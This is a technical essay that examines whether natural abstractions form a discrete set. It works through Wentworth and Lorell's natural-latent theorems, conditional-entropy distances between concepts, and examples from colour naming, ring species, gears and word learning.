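In his December 2022 post *Take 4*, Charlie Steiner writes that it is "perfectly possible to have a continuum" of abstractions. His main example is "human values". People have several ways of talking about one another, each with its own abstractions, and more than one of those abstractions is called "human values". Steiner thinks that if any of them is natural, nearly all of them probably are. Someone who wants an AI to aim at a particular one must then choose examples much more carefully, because the structure of the world mostly,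 but not fully, determines which one the examples pick out.

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that naturalness comes in degrees. An abstraction is more natural if efficient learning algorithms favour it more strongly and if it is simpler to find inside efficient representations of the world. AI systems should then use the most natural concept in a cluster of similar ones. The post presents this conclusion as tentative.

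If we think of naturalness as height on a landscape, discreteness in this reply is a claim about the peaks, which can be far apart even though every point on the landscape has others arbitrarily close to it. How well the reply works depends on how steep the peaks are. Minds with slightly different needs will all end up near the top of a sharp peak, but along a flat ridge a small difference in needs could move a mind a long way, and the abstractions would again form a continuum.

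### One way to make the claim exact

Wentworth's comment does not say how to measure closeness. The definition below is a reconstruction, which uses conditional entropy to measure the distance between two abstractions A and B:

d(A, B) = H(A|B) + H(B|A).

This adds together what each variable leaves uncertain about the other. It is zero exactly when the two are equivalent, so equivalent variables count as one abstraction. Wentworth and Lorell likewise care about natural latents only "up to isomorphism", meaning they treat variables that carry the same information as the same. For an ideal gas, for example, any two of pressure, temperature and density determine the third, so every pair carries the same information.

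The measure also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Someone who knows C could work out A by first working out B, so H(A|C) can't exceed H(B|C) + H(A|B). The same argument applies to H(C|A).

The toy gear has four speeds and two temperatures, with all eight combinations equally likely, so speed carries 2 bits and temperature carries 1 bit. Speed and temperature are 3 bits apart because neither gives any information about the other. Speed is 1 bit from the pair of them together, and temperature is 2 bits from the pair. If these three are the only natural abstractions of the gear, any two of them are at least 1 bit apart. But the 4,140 ways of grouping the eight states include many pairs that are only a quarter of a bit apart, such as the grouping that keeps all eight states separate and one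 that merges just two of them.

We can then call a set of candidate abstractions discrete, with tolerance ε and gap δ, if it divides into groups such that:

- any two candidates in the same group are at most ε apart, and
- any two candidates in different groups are at least δ apart, where δ is much larger than ε.

Each group counts as one natural abstraction, and ε is the ambiguity that Chan, Lang and Jenner allow. This also gives "pointing closely enough" an exact meaning. A description less than (δ − ε)/2 from some member of a group is closer to every member of that group than to anything outside it. With a gap δ of 1 bit and a tolerance ε of 0.1 bits, a description less than 0.45 bits from a member is close enough. As the gap shrinks, the description must become more accurate, which is Steiner's worry.

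The blends of speed and temperature fail this test. Suppose the logarithms of ω and T vary independently, each following a bell curve, and we measure each in units of its own standard deviation. Each blend then corresponds to a direction, with pure speed at 0° and pure temperature at 90°. If we record every blend to a tenth of a standard deviation, speed and temperature are about 10.7 bits apart, but blends a tenth of a degree apart differ by only about 0.24 bits. Nine hundred such steps lead from speed to temperature, and smaller steps would make the distance between neighboring blends even smaller. Since no wide gap separates the blends, they would all have to form a single group, but speed and temperature are much too far apart to belong to the same group.

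This calculation requires rounding to a realistic precision, fixed before any gaps are measured. At infinite precision, any two blends that aren't equivalent are infinitely far apart, because no finite number of bits can supply all the missing decimal places. Every blend would then look isolated, and the claim would be trivially true.

The distance also understates how different rare events are. Two independent events that each happen one time in a thousand are only 0.023 bits apart, because both are nearly always absent. Dividing the distance by H(A,B), the entropy of the two variables together, corrects this. The result is 0 for equivalent variables and 1 for independent ones, so the two rare events are then as far apart as possible.

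Even the corrected measure depends on how often two concepts disagree and doesn't account for how much the disagreement matters. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post worried that "good" and "seems good but is actually bad" might both be natural abstractions, and that a model could learn any mixture of the two. If half of all cases are good and appearances mislead in one case in a thousand, "good" and "seems good" differ by about 2% on the corrected scale, though few people would accept one as a version of the other.

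### Two people's notions of snow

Suppose two people each call a fifth of wet days snowy but disagree about one wet day in 200, when the snow is half melted. Their notions of snow are about 0.09 bits apart. If a quarter of wet days bring frozen precipitation, including hail, then "snow" and "frozen precipitation" are 0.45 bits apart. Wentworth's statement, taken literally, doesn't allow two notions of snow that are this close but not identical, though the version with a tolerance does, because 0.09 bits is a fifth of the distance to the next concept.

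*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much people's concepts differ by asking 1,799 people to judge similarities among ten animals or ten American politicians. Each person had one target, such as a finch, and answered 36 questions of the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Everyone saw each question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so the answers weren't random. The researchers used a statistical model that favored fewer groups to sort people by the similarity of their answers. They estimate that even common noun concepts have at least ten to thirty variants in the population. Participants also expected more people to agree with them than did.

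This counts against the idea that people who use the word "finch" have the same concept in mind, but it doesn't clearly count against discreteness. The model estimates the number of groups, and it would still divide people into groups if their concepts varied smoothly. If the variants are real and well separated, the set of concepts is discrete, but people share it less than they think. Two people could also agree about which birds are finches while one compares animals by ancestry and the other by where they live.

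Marti and colleagues also report that different people agreed only 50% of the time on average, ranging from 33% to 62% across concepts. These figures are hard to interpret, because when a question has two possible answers, randomly chosen pairs from a large group must agree at least about half the time, however divided the group is. The 33% therefore can't be simple agreement between pairs.

Wentworth allows that some people have finer concepts than others. In his example, a language has seventeen notions of snow, and he expects each to be as unambiguous as the single English one. *Avoiding Conflict* notes that differences in expertise have a similar effect among speakers of the same language. By the distance measure, a seventeen-way concept is clearly separate from plain snow. If snow falls on a fifth of wet days and the seventeen kinds are equally common, the finer concept carries 0.8 bits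 more than the plain one.

Discreteness is harder to establish among the finer concepts. Merging two of the seventeen kinds of snow changes the concept by only 0.02 bits, and there are about 83 billion ways of grouping seventeen kinds. These seventeen are a natural choice only if each kind differs from the rest in many ways at once, as powder and crust differ in how they look, how they sound underfoot and how they bear weight.

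People can also use the same word for concepts at different levels of detail. Another comment on Wentworth and Lorell's post gives the example of someone who lives where the only trees are firs. That person's concept of a tree includes everything that firs have in common, so an acacia doesn't fit it. The commenter proposes treating "tree" as an abstraction over kinds of tree, one level above "fir". If the levels are discrete, this person should jump from one concept to the other when they encounter other kinds of tree, without settling on a concept in between.

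### Thresholds and precision

People can move the threshold for "hot". If daily temperatures are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40 °C, "above 25" is 0.29 bits from "above 26" and 0.045 bits from "above 25.1". Small steps like these lead from "above 15" to "above 35", which are 1.3 bits apart. These versions of "hot" therefore fail the test for the same reason as the blends of speed and temperature.

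Some movable thresholds are harmless, though. In a computer chip, one engineer might count a wire as "on" above 0.4 volts and another above 0.6 volts. If the wire is on half the time and only one reading in a million falls in the gap between those values, the two definitions are just 0.00004 bits apart, which makes them the same abstraction for practical purposes.

Wentworth and Lorell point out that when a gas cools until it becomes solid, the natural latents change. Each small piece of the solid reveals the position and orientation of the whole, which was not true of the gas. Observers therefore cannot choose the threshold for "solid" as they can for "hot". A defender of the agenda could say that temperature and "solid" are natural abstractions, while "hot" is a comparison that people make using temperature.

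Many everyday categories seem closer to "hot". Marti and colleagues cite work by the linguist William Labov, who found that people draw the line between cups and bowls at different combinations of height and width, and disagree more about odd shapes than typical ones. The different lines would hardly matter if potters made few vessels with in-between proportions, as with the voltages, but if they made many, people would have a range of slightly different concepts of a cup.

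Rounding raises a related problem. A thermometer that reads to the nearest degree and one that reads to the nearest tenth of a degree give variables that are 3.3 bits apart, although most people would say both measure temperature. In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Wentworth argues that chaos limits how freely observers can choose a summary. It makes the fine details of a gas unpredictable to anyone with instruments of limited precision, so their observations already determine that pressure, volume and temperature are the useful summary. Observers can only choose to discard more information.

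Rounding requires choosing how precise to be. Redundancy limits how fine the rounding can be, because digits that different parts of a system don't share cannot be redundant. However, the limit depends on the size of the parts. In the gear, using a patch with four times as many atoms halves the thermal error, which reveals about one more binary digit of the speed. All the coarser roundings also remain available. When rounding to whole degrees, one can also shift the boundaries up or down by any amount, which produces another continuous family.

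A better answer uses Wentworth's distinction, from the comments on the same dialogue, between realising that a variable exists and knowing its value. Biologists could tell that members of a tree species must share some hidden inherited information long before anyone could read a genome. Likewise, two people with different thermometers have the same variable in mind but know its value to different precisions. On this view, the distance measure should compare the variables people mean rather than their readings. This handles rounding well, but it doesn't help with "hot", because two people with perfect thermometers could still disagree about whether something is hot.

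### Colours

Colour is a harder case because colours vary continuously, while languages divide them among a limited number of words. The main data come from the World Color Survey, which recorded how speakers of 110 languages in nonindustrialised societies name 330 coloured chips. Languages differ in how many basic colour words they have. English has one main word for blue, while Italian has *azzurro* and *blu*. But *Comparing Distributions of Color Words* recounts an earlier study of twenty languages, in which Brent Berlin and Paul Kay found that the borders between colour words tend to fall in roughly the same places.

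Whether the colour systems are discrete depends heavily on how rough the agreement is. Suppose that "green" and "blue" each cover 33 of the 330 chips and that all chips are equally likely. Splitting blue in half changes the naming system by 0.10 bits, while moving the border between green and blue by four chips changes it by 0.11 bits. A fairly small movement of a border can therefore matter as much as an extra word. Speakers of the same language don't all agree on the borders either. In *The color communication game*, Brown and Lindsey (2023) studied pairs of English and Somali speakers in which one person named a colour sample and the other guessed which sample it was. They describe clear diversity in naming within a typical language.

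Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues explained colour naming as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Accuracy is how well a listener can recover the colour the speaker had in mind, and complexity is how many bits the words carry about that colour. Each level of complexity has a maximum accuracy, and these maxima form a continuous curve. The languages in the survey lie close to this curve, a result that *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* reproduced. Systems on the curve are efficient, including one with a single word for all colours and one with a separate word for each. Efficiency therefore limits naming systems to those on or near the curve, but it doesn't reduce them to a discrete set.

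Real languages occupy only a short stretch of the curve, towards the simple end. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, found that artificial networks develop systems in about the same part of the curve. One network received a coloured chip and sent one of 1,024 possible words to another network, which had to pick the right chip out of two. There were more words than chips, so each chip could have had its own word. Instead, the networks developed systems that carried between 0.84 and 2.8 bits, within the human range, even though more complex systems would have let them pick the right chip every time.

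When the networks then exchanged increasingly continuous messages instead of separate words, their colour-naming systems became more complex and eventually stopped being efficient. The colours stayed the same, so their structure alone wasn't enough to produce the simple human-like systems in this experiment, which depended on the networks having to communicate in separate words.

Some divisions of colour may still suit real objects better than others. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* describes an attempt to derive colour words from photographs by grouping colours in whatever way best identifies objects such as apples and bananas. The attempt had some success in finding colour classes. For now, it is easier to argue that colour itself is a natural abstraction than that "blue" is, since any small patch of a bicycle's paint reveals the bicycle's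 colour.

### Species that grade into one another

Wentworth and Lorell treat a category like "dog" as a cluster of individuals that resemble one another in many ways. A standard clustering algorithm starts with a guess at each cluster's centre, assigns each individual to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Different starting guesses can lead to different results, but Wentworth and Lorell say there are usually only a few possible results, with nothing in between. In the comments, Wentworth says such solutions are typically "locally unique", meaning that no other solution lies right next to them.

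This depends on how the individuals are distributed. If the points lie evenly around a ring and the algorithm looks for two clusters, cutting the ring in half along any diameter gives a solution, so two solutions can differ by an arbitrarily small rotation. Some living populations are similar. For example, a thousand equally large populations might live along a coast, each interbreeding with its neighbours, but with the populations at the two ends too different to interbreed. Dividing them into two species after the 500th population or after the 501st gives categories only 0.02 bits apart, and there is no biological reason to prefer either division.

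Dogs and cats don't have this problem today because no living animals fill the space between them. Their ancestors did, in an unbroken series of parents and offspring leading back to a common ancestor. The gap between the two concepts therefore depends on which animals one includes. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about minivans and pickup trucks, which form two clusters only as long as manufacturers don't build many vehicles in between. They present this as a reason to think that clusters are facts about the world, since someone who wants different clusters has to build different vehicles. But it also means that discreteness can hold for some groups of things and not others, and can be lost over time.

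### Definitions and intuitive concepts

Wentworth anticipated the objection that people would define the same word slightly differently. He replies that definitions can vary continuously, but the brain doesn't represent the meanings of words as definitions. When people first saw under a microscope that wood was made of cells, they kept their concept of a tree and learned something new about trees, rather than concluding that these things weren't trees because trees by definition had no cells.

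The reply works best when there is a gap in the world and the definitions differ only in where they draw a line through it. The engineers' voltage thresholds and most definitions of "dog" are clear examples. The reply also works when people misuse a word. A commenter on *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* imagines people who use the species name of the whitebark pine for the stunted, shrub-like form it takes on high mountains. Many of these pines grow upright, and other species can be stunted too, so anyone who examines enough features of the trees will still need the concept of the species, whatever they call it. For snow, the reply may explain why people draw the line at sleet differently when asked, but it can't show that their intuitions match.

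It doesn't help with "hot" or with a chain of interbreeding populations, where people could disagree about particular days and animals without giving any definitions. The colour studies, in which participants simply name what they see, don't rely on definitions either, and neither do the similarity judgements that Marti and colleagues collected. Anyone who argues that such answers fail to capture the intuitive concept needs another way to identify that concept, whether from people's behaviour or from the internals of a trained network.

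## What the theorems prove about uniqueness, and what they leave open

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem shows that, for any one choice of parts, a system cannot have many unrelated natural latents. If it could, the definition would do little to support the idea of a discrete set. However, the theorem establishes only uniqueness, which is weaker than discreteness.

### A mediator determines every redundant variable

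Wentworth and Lorell prove that if M is a mediator and R is a redundant variable over the same parts, X1 and X2, then M determines R.

To see why, suppose R is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, and either of two patches of the photograph shows it. Suppose someone knows M but still can't tell whether the bicycle is red or blue. If they look at the first patch and see red, they learn that the second patch is red too. But M is a mediator, so once they know M, the first patch can't help them predict the second. M must therefore already determine the colour.

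The same argument works when the conditions hold only approximately. Let ε_med be the most information that the parts still share once M is known, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty about R that remains once either part alone is known.

- Someone who knows M has H(R|M) bits of uncertainty about R. Seeing X1 would reduce this to at most ε_red, so X1 supplies at least H(R|M) − ε_red bits about R.
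- X2 determines R to within ε_red. All but ε_red of what X1 supplies about R is therefore also information about X2.
- X1 therefore supplies at least H(R|M) − 2ε_red bits about X2 to someone who knows M. Since M is a mediator, this can't exceed ε_med.

Rearranging gives the theorem: H(R|M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof using entropies. This proof needs only two non-overlapping groups of parts, however many parts there are. According to the post, nearly the same proof works if we replace entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. That version applies to particular objects without assigning them probabilities.

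Wentworth and Lorell test the bound on their two batches of 1,000 coin flips. The coin's bias is an exact mediator, so ε_med is zero, and ε_red is the 0.058 bits of uncertainty that the second batch leaves about the majority in the first. By the theorem, the bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits (2 × 0.058). We can halve this bound because the first batch determines its own majority exactly, so only the second contributes error. The actual uncertainty is lower still, about 0.041 bits, because the exact bias is more informative than another thousand flips.

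The converse fails. The majority doesn't determine the bias, and it isn't a mediator either, because it accounts for only 0.94 of the about 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share. They share that much because each gives a fairly precise estimate of the bias.

### One natural latent for each choice of parts

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant variable, so the theorem applies to it in both roles. Every mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. It also determines every redundant variable, which makes it the largest redundant variable. If a system has two natural latents over the same parts, each determines the other, so they are equivalent.

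When two natural latents satisfy the conditions only approximately, with errors ε_med and ε_red, each leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about the other. The distance d from the previous section adds the two directions together, so it is at most 2ε_med + 4ε_red. In the noisy two-block example, the label of X1 and the label of X2 are both natural latents with ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.081. The theorem bounds the distance between them at 0.32 bits, and the actual distance is 0.16 bits.

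A set of abstractions is discrete only if its members fall into tight groups with wide gaps between them. The theorem shows that the natural latents over one choice of parts form a single tight group, and it bounds how much they can differ. It doesn't show whether there are wide gaps between groups, because those gaps would be between natural latents over different choices of parts.

### Translation between two minds

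Wentworth and Lorell use the theorem to ask when one mind can be sure that another mind's concepts contain its own. Alice and Bob have models of the same observations that make identical predictions, and they agree on how to divide the observations into two parts. Each uses a latent variable as a mediator to explain what the two parts share, but their variables may otherwise be completely different. Alice wants to be sure that any variable Bob might use determines hers.

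Alice has this guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent. A natural latent is sufficient because Bob's variable is a mediator, and every mediator determines a natural latent. It is necessary because each part is also a mediator, so Bob might use X1 or X2 as his latent variable. Alice's variable must therefore be computable from either part, which is the redundancy condition.

A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post noted that without the assumption that Alice's own variable is a mediator, she could choose a constant. Every variable determines a constant, so translation would be guaranteed but would convey no information.

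The theorem guarantees that Bob has the information in Alice's concept, but he may not use that concept himself. If Bob tracks X1 in full, he could work out the block label from it even if he has never thought of blocks. Wentworth and Lorell offer only intuitive reasons to expect Bob to use the concept. A mind with limited room for intermediate results has a reason to prefer the smallest mediator, and a mind that can't rely on any single input has a reason to track the information that all of its inputs share. The theorem also puts no limit on how much computation it takes to translate Bob's concepts into Alice's.

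### A gear with two bits

Uniqueness excludes some of the unwanted blends of speed and temperature. Wentworth and Lorell's paper doesn't work through such a case, but a simple example can show it. Suppose a gear is either fast or slow (ω = 1 or 0) and either hot or cold (T = 1 or 0), with all four combinations equally likely. Any patch of the gear reveals both bits, and the patches are otherwise independent. Two patches then share 2 bits of information, and we can calculate how much of this each candidate abstraction leaves unexplained.

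| Abstraction | Shared information left unexplained |
|---|---|
| ω alone | 1 bit |
| T alone | 1 bit |
| ω + T | 0.5 bits |
| The pair (ω, T) | 0 bits |
| The pair (ω, ω XOR T) | 0 bits |

Every row is redundant, since any patch reveals both bits. The sum ω + T fails as a mediator because it equals 1 half the time, when the gear could be either fast and cold or slow and hot. One patch would show which, and so help predict the other patch. The theorem therefore excludes the sum as a natural latent, but it also excludes speed alone and temperature alone for the same reason, and both are worse mediators than the sum.

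Only the full pair, ω and T, passes. The four states can be grouped in 15 ways, and the natural latent is the grouping that keeps all four separate. For the larger gear, with four speeds and two temperatures, only one of the 4,140 groupings is a natural latent. This is a strong result about the total information that patches share, but it doesn't divide that information into concepts. The last row of the table describes the same natural latent as the row above it, because anyone who knows ω and ω XOR T can work out T. A mind that thinks in terms of "fast" and "fast or hot but not both" therefore has the same information as one that thinks in terms of "fast" and "hot".

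Requiring the components to be statistically independent does not help either. Speed and temperature are independent in this example, but so are speed and the XOR. Any two of the previous section's bell-curve blends are also independent if they are at right angles to each other.

Statisticians face this problem when they separate mixed signals. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that independence singles out the original signals if the mixtures are weighted sums and at most one of the signals follows a bell curve. Under those two assumptions, the continuous family of blends would shrink to a discrete set, but redundancy guarantees neither. Comon's result doesn't cover the two-bit gear, because XOR is not a weighted sum.

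### Other parts can separate speed from temperature

The answer changes if the gear meshes with a second gear of the same size. The two must turn at the same speed, but their temperatures can differ. If each whole gear counts as a part, speed is the natural latent, because it can be determined from either gear and the gears are independent once it is known. The XOR no longer qualifies, because the second gear gives no information about the first gear's temperature.

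Temperature can be isolated in the same way. A gear and its stationary housing may reach the same temperature, but the housing doesn't turn, so temperature is the natural latent over those two parts. Speed, temperature and the pair of them are therefore the natural latents for three different choices of parts. Any two of these latents are at least 1 bit apart, so they form the discrete set that the agenda's researchers hope for.

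This depends on which other objects are in the room, though. If someone wires up a warning light that comes on when exactly one of "fast" and "hot" is true, the XOR is the natural latent over the gear and the light. Similarly, if a dial displays some blend of speed and temperature, that blend is the natural latent over the gear and the dial. A wall of dials with slightly different exponents in their blends would produce a continuous range of natural latents. Workshops contain many meshed gears and few such dials, but that is an empirical fact about workshops and doesn't follow from the theorems.

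Researchers have begun to study this kind of pattern. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation resembles natural latents in its goals and methods, as the post *Condensation* explains. According to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026), the theory gives conditions under which two agents will use the same latent variables, and conditions under which they won't. In an example from *Research directions in condensation varieties of objectivity*, the latent variables are the unknown biases of several dice, and each observation is informative about some of the dice but not others. Speed and temperature are like two of these dice, and the second gear is an observation that involves only one of them.

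A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 post about noisy latents, discussed below, similarly suggested classifying each abstraction by the collections of parts that reveal it, and preferring abstractions that many small collections reveal. The commenter was thinking of a group of agents who see different but overlapping things, and wanted to identify what any given subgroup has in common.

But overlapping collections can also produce natural latents that differ only slightly from one to the next. For example, suppose a long coast road has a thousand villages, each of which is wet or dry today, independently of the rest. Every town along the road has two newspapers, which both print the weather for the same hundred nearby villages and have nothing else in common. The list of a hundred wet-or-dry entries is an exact natural latent over the town's two papers. The next town's papers replace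 one village on the list, so their natural latent is only 2 bits away, out of 101 bits for both lists together. After a hundred such steps, the list shares no villages with the first. Each town has a unique natural latent, but the whole set is close to a continuum, so discreteness does not follow from redundancy and mediation alone.

### Latents with noise of their own

Uniqueness also depends on the strict redundancy condition, H(Λ|Xi) ≤ ε. A looser condition requires only that one part adds almost nothing about Λ once the other is known. Under the looser condition, the block label with one private coin flip attached is a natural latent, and so is the label with a thousand attached. These two latents can differ by about a thousand bits. Wentworth and Lorell call natural latents "stochastic" under the looser condition and "deterministic" under the strict one.

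A reader of their post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave a more physical example. The temperature of a room affects whether your mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Given the temperature, neither sign helps predict the other, and once you have seen the mirror, your skin adds almost nothing about the temperature. Temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, although neither sign reveals its exact value. Wentworth thought the deterministic natural latent would probably be whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs. He added that the example works only if goose pimples appear in approximately the same range. A discussion of *$500 Bounty Problem* describes a latent variable whose first binary digit holds nearly all the relevant information. The later digits are largely random, so discarding them loses little.

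Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable error. They announced a proof in August 2025, but it relied on the resampling claim that Gillen and Harwood refuted, and Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair it. A year later, Lorell (2026) published a new proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. He produced it with the help of AI models and wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

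Lorell's proof shows that some deterministic latent Γ has a total error of at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic latent V. The total error for V is I(X1;X2|V) + I(V;X1|X2) + I(V;X2|X1), where the first term measures the mediation error and the other two measure the redundancy error. For Γ, it is I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2).

A constant this large makes the guarantee trivial in many cases. If two parts share 1 bit of information, a Γ that never varies has a total error of 1 bit, so the theorem improves on this only when the stochastic error is below about 0.0006 bits. Commenters soon reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, which raises that threshold to about 0.01 bits. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true constant is near 2, and one commenter reported a proof that it is at least 1.948. The same commenter extended the theorem to any number of parts, with a constant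 that depends on that number.

There is good reason to believe the result, because another commenter had independently written the conjecture in Lean, without AI, and confirmed that the proof also establishes that version. But it offers little understanding so far, since Lorell did not write the argument in prose and said he hadn't gone through its internals carefully.

A stronger version, in which the mediation error doesn't rise at all, is false. A commenter posted a counterexample from the AI model Claude Opus 5. Let X1 be a fair coin flip and X2 a slightly unreliable copy of it. Let V reveal X1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise show a blank. This V explains 1% of what the two parts share, with 1% of the redundancy error of using X1 itself. A deterministic variable must either be constant, and explain nothing, or have at least the full redundancy error, which is a hundred times larger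 than V's. If we allow the mediation error to rise slightly, the constant is good enough and the counterexample no longer applies.

### The telephone theorem

Before he worked on natural latents, Wentworth often relied on the telephone theorem for the idea that distant parts of the world interact only through a small summary. The theorem is about a chain of layers M1 → M2 → M3 → ..., where each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it. We can think of the layers as shells around a gear, each enclosing the last.

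The information that layer Mn carries about M1 can never increase along the chain, because each layer depends on M1 only through the layer before it. Since this information also can't fall below zero, it must converge, so each step far enough along the chain loses almost none of it. The probabilities an observer would assign to M1 after seeing a distant layer are therefore almost the same as after seeing the next one, and these probabilities are the "summary" that survives.

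For example, suppose the first layer holds two random bits. Each step copies the first bit perfectly and flips the second with probability 0.1. After 20 steps, the first bit is intact, but only about 0.0001 bits of information about the second remain.

Information can survive across infinitely many layers even if no layer passes it on exactly. Suppose each layer holds a number and passes it on with a random error, typically of 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on. The errors shrink so quickly that even infinitely many of them typically add up to only about 0.6, so someone at the far end can still estimate the original number well.

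The theorem doesn't show that the summary is small. If every layer copies a gigabyte file without error, the theorem holds and the summary is the whole gigabyte. It also doesn't show that abstractions are discrete. If the layers around a gear pass on both its speed and its temperature, they also pass on every blend of the two, and the summary is still the pair.

Wentworth had described the claim about low-dimensional summaries as basically proven. After Chan, Lang and Jenner challenged this in 2023, he agreed that he had been overexcited and had claimed too much. He explained that intuitions from physics had led him, for a while, to treat constraints between layers as if they implied low dimension in practice. He now thought this was arguably false in general.

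Wentworth had also hoped to use a generalised form of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, a classical result in statistics. It assumes that a low-dimensional summary exists and shows that most of the variables must then follow probability distributions from a simple class called the exponential family. So it could describe small summaries but could not prove that they exist. His attempt to connect the theorem to redundant information failed, and he told the reviewers he thought there was an 80% chance that the statement he had been trying to prove was false.

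### Who chooses the parts

All these results take the parts as given, and Alice and Bob's guarantee holds only if they agree on the parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner give an example where the choice of parts changes the result. Two particles on a line are either both to the left of some point or both to the right. Suppose each is about a metre from the point, with an independent bell-curve jitter of 10 centimetres. Either particle's position reveals the side, so the side is a natural latent carrying 1 bit.

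But physicists may describe the same particles by their centre of mass and their separation. The centre of mass reveals the side. The separation depends only on the jitter, and with jitter of this kind it is independent of the centre of mass. The two new parts therefore share no information, so their natural latent is a constant, and the side is no longer a natural abstraction even though the particles are the same.

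Wentworth replies by appealing to locality, as described earlier, and adds that a mind's senses don't normally deliver a mixture of several distant places. The description used within each patch doesn't matter, because relabelling a patch's values leaves all the entropies unchanged. He has some support from physics. A physicist who commented on the review studies how to define the branches of a quantum wavefunction using information that many separate regions record. His field has the same problem with the choice of variables, and he and several colleagues also solve it by allowing any change of description within a patch of space but none that mixes patches.

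A series of changes that each mix only neighbouring patches can eventually mix everything. In a row of a thousand patches, mixing the first with the second, then the second with the third, and so on produces a variable that depends on all of them by the 999th step. It is hard to say at which step the description stops being local. Wentworth's proposal to resample small groups of patches together doesn't fully solve the problem, since mixing within a small group can still change which information is redundant.

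Small disagreements about the parts may not matter much, however. Rotating the axes takes us gradually from the two positions, at 0°, to the centre of mass and separation (apart from scale), at 45°. At 30°, the less informative of the two variables still gives the wrong side only about once in 8,000 cases, so the side is still an excellent natural latent. At 40° that variable is wrong about one time in nine, and at 45° it is useless. The natural latent therefore stays the same over most of the range and then fades away. Unlike the newspapers on the coast road, this example does not produce a continuous range of abstractions, even though there is a continuous range of ways to choose the parts.

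### Finite distances

The telephone theorem describes what information survives over an infinite distance, but most useful abstractions don't survive that far. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that a gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away but is lost in the noise by the time it reaches another galaxy. Another critic similarly objected that Wentworth's resampling result required infinitely many variables, because he wanted a theory of concepts such as "window", which have only finitely many instances.

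Wentworth agreed that finite approximations were the right goal, and later said they had been harder than he expected. Partly in response, he and Lorell introduced natural latents as a framework that handles approximation well. The theorem about mediators and redundant variables applies to two finite parts with a stated error, so this objection doesn't affect it. But the theorem doesn't establish whether a good natural latent exists at a given distance.

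Wentworth and Lorell expect an approximate natural latent when a process has two well-separated timescales. If, after some number of steps, one component of the state has almost certainly stayed the same and the rest has been thoroughly scrambled, the conserved component is an approximate natural latent between the first state and the last. The chain with two bits behaves this way even if it copies both bits imperfectly. Suppose each step miscopies the first bit once in 100,000 times and the second once in ten. After 20 steps, 0.997 bits of information about the first bit remain and almost none about the second, so the first bit is a very good natural latent. After a million steps, both are gone. No information survives in the infinite limit, but the first bit alone survives for a long stretch before it.

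If the system also has a third bit that each step gets wrong 1% of the time, 0.35 bits of information about it remain after 20 steps. An abstraction that includes this bit has 0.65 bits of redundancy error, and one that omits it fails to explain 0.35 bits that the layers share. If a system has many quantities, with error rates spread smoothly from very low to very high, some of them will be half lost at every distance. No distance then has a good natural latent, and the list of things worth tracking shrinks gradually with distance. The theorems don't settle whether real systems have clearly separate levels of abstraction or pass smoothly from one level to the next, a question Chan, Lang and Jenner raise.

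They also describe a later version of the telephone theorem, unpublished at the time, that doesn't need the chain. It starts with a target variable Y and many parts, then removes the parts one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. The total loss can't exceed H(Y), so with a thousand parts and a 1-bit target, at least one step must lose no more than 0.001 bits. Because each step removes the part that loses the most, removing any other part at that stage would lose no more. The remaining information is therefore weakly redundant, and the hypothesis is that interesting abstractions are found at such plateaus.

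The plateau can contain no information, though. Suppose a light is on whenever an odd number of its thousand switches are up, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Removing one switch then loses all the information about the light, so there is none left to lose when more are removed.

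## Arguments for expecting a discrete set, and the objections to them

Redundancy and mediation are compatible with a continuum of abstractions, so anyone who expects a discrete set needs another reason. Wentworth and Lorell argue for discreteness from how quickly people learn words and from how clustering algorithms behave. Wentworth also argues that minds with different goals need much the same information, because little information stays relevant far from its source. None of these arguments proves that the set is discrete.

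### Learning a word from a few examples

A one-megabyte image contains 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images. A rule for deciding whether an image contains a dog must answer yes or no for each one, so there are 2^(2^8,000,000) possible rules. Wentworth and Lorell point out that identifying an arbitrary rule would take roughly as many labelled examples as there are images. Yet people usually work out what someone means by "dog" from one to five examples.

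The argument from this fact to discreteness has five steps:

1. People learn what a word means from a small number of labelled examples, k.
2. Each yes-or-no label can at best halve the candidates, so k labels separate at most 2^k of them. Five labels separate 32.
3. Before the first example, the learner must therefore have reduced the candidates to a small number.
4. The learner did this without labels, by noticing patterns in the world that other people also notice.
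5. The possible meanings therefore form a discrete set.

If the second step were literally true, children could not learn as many words as they do. *Possible names* (Bloom, 1994) cites an estimate that children learn about nine new words a day between the ages of 18 months and six years, or nearly 15,000 in total. Identifying one of 15,000 meanings takes at least 14 yes-or-no labels.

The limit of 2^k applies only when someone fixes the images in advance, so that the labels are the only source of information. A parent who says "apple" usually picks a moment when an apple is in view, and most scenes contain no instance of most concepts. If a child has 15,000 candidate concepts and the scene contains instances of 20 of them, one example narrows the candidates to 20. After a second example in an unrelated scene, at least one wrong candidate remains only about one time in 40.

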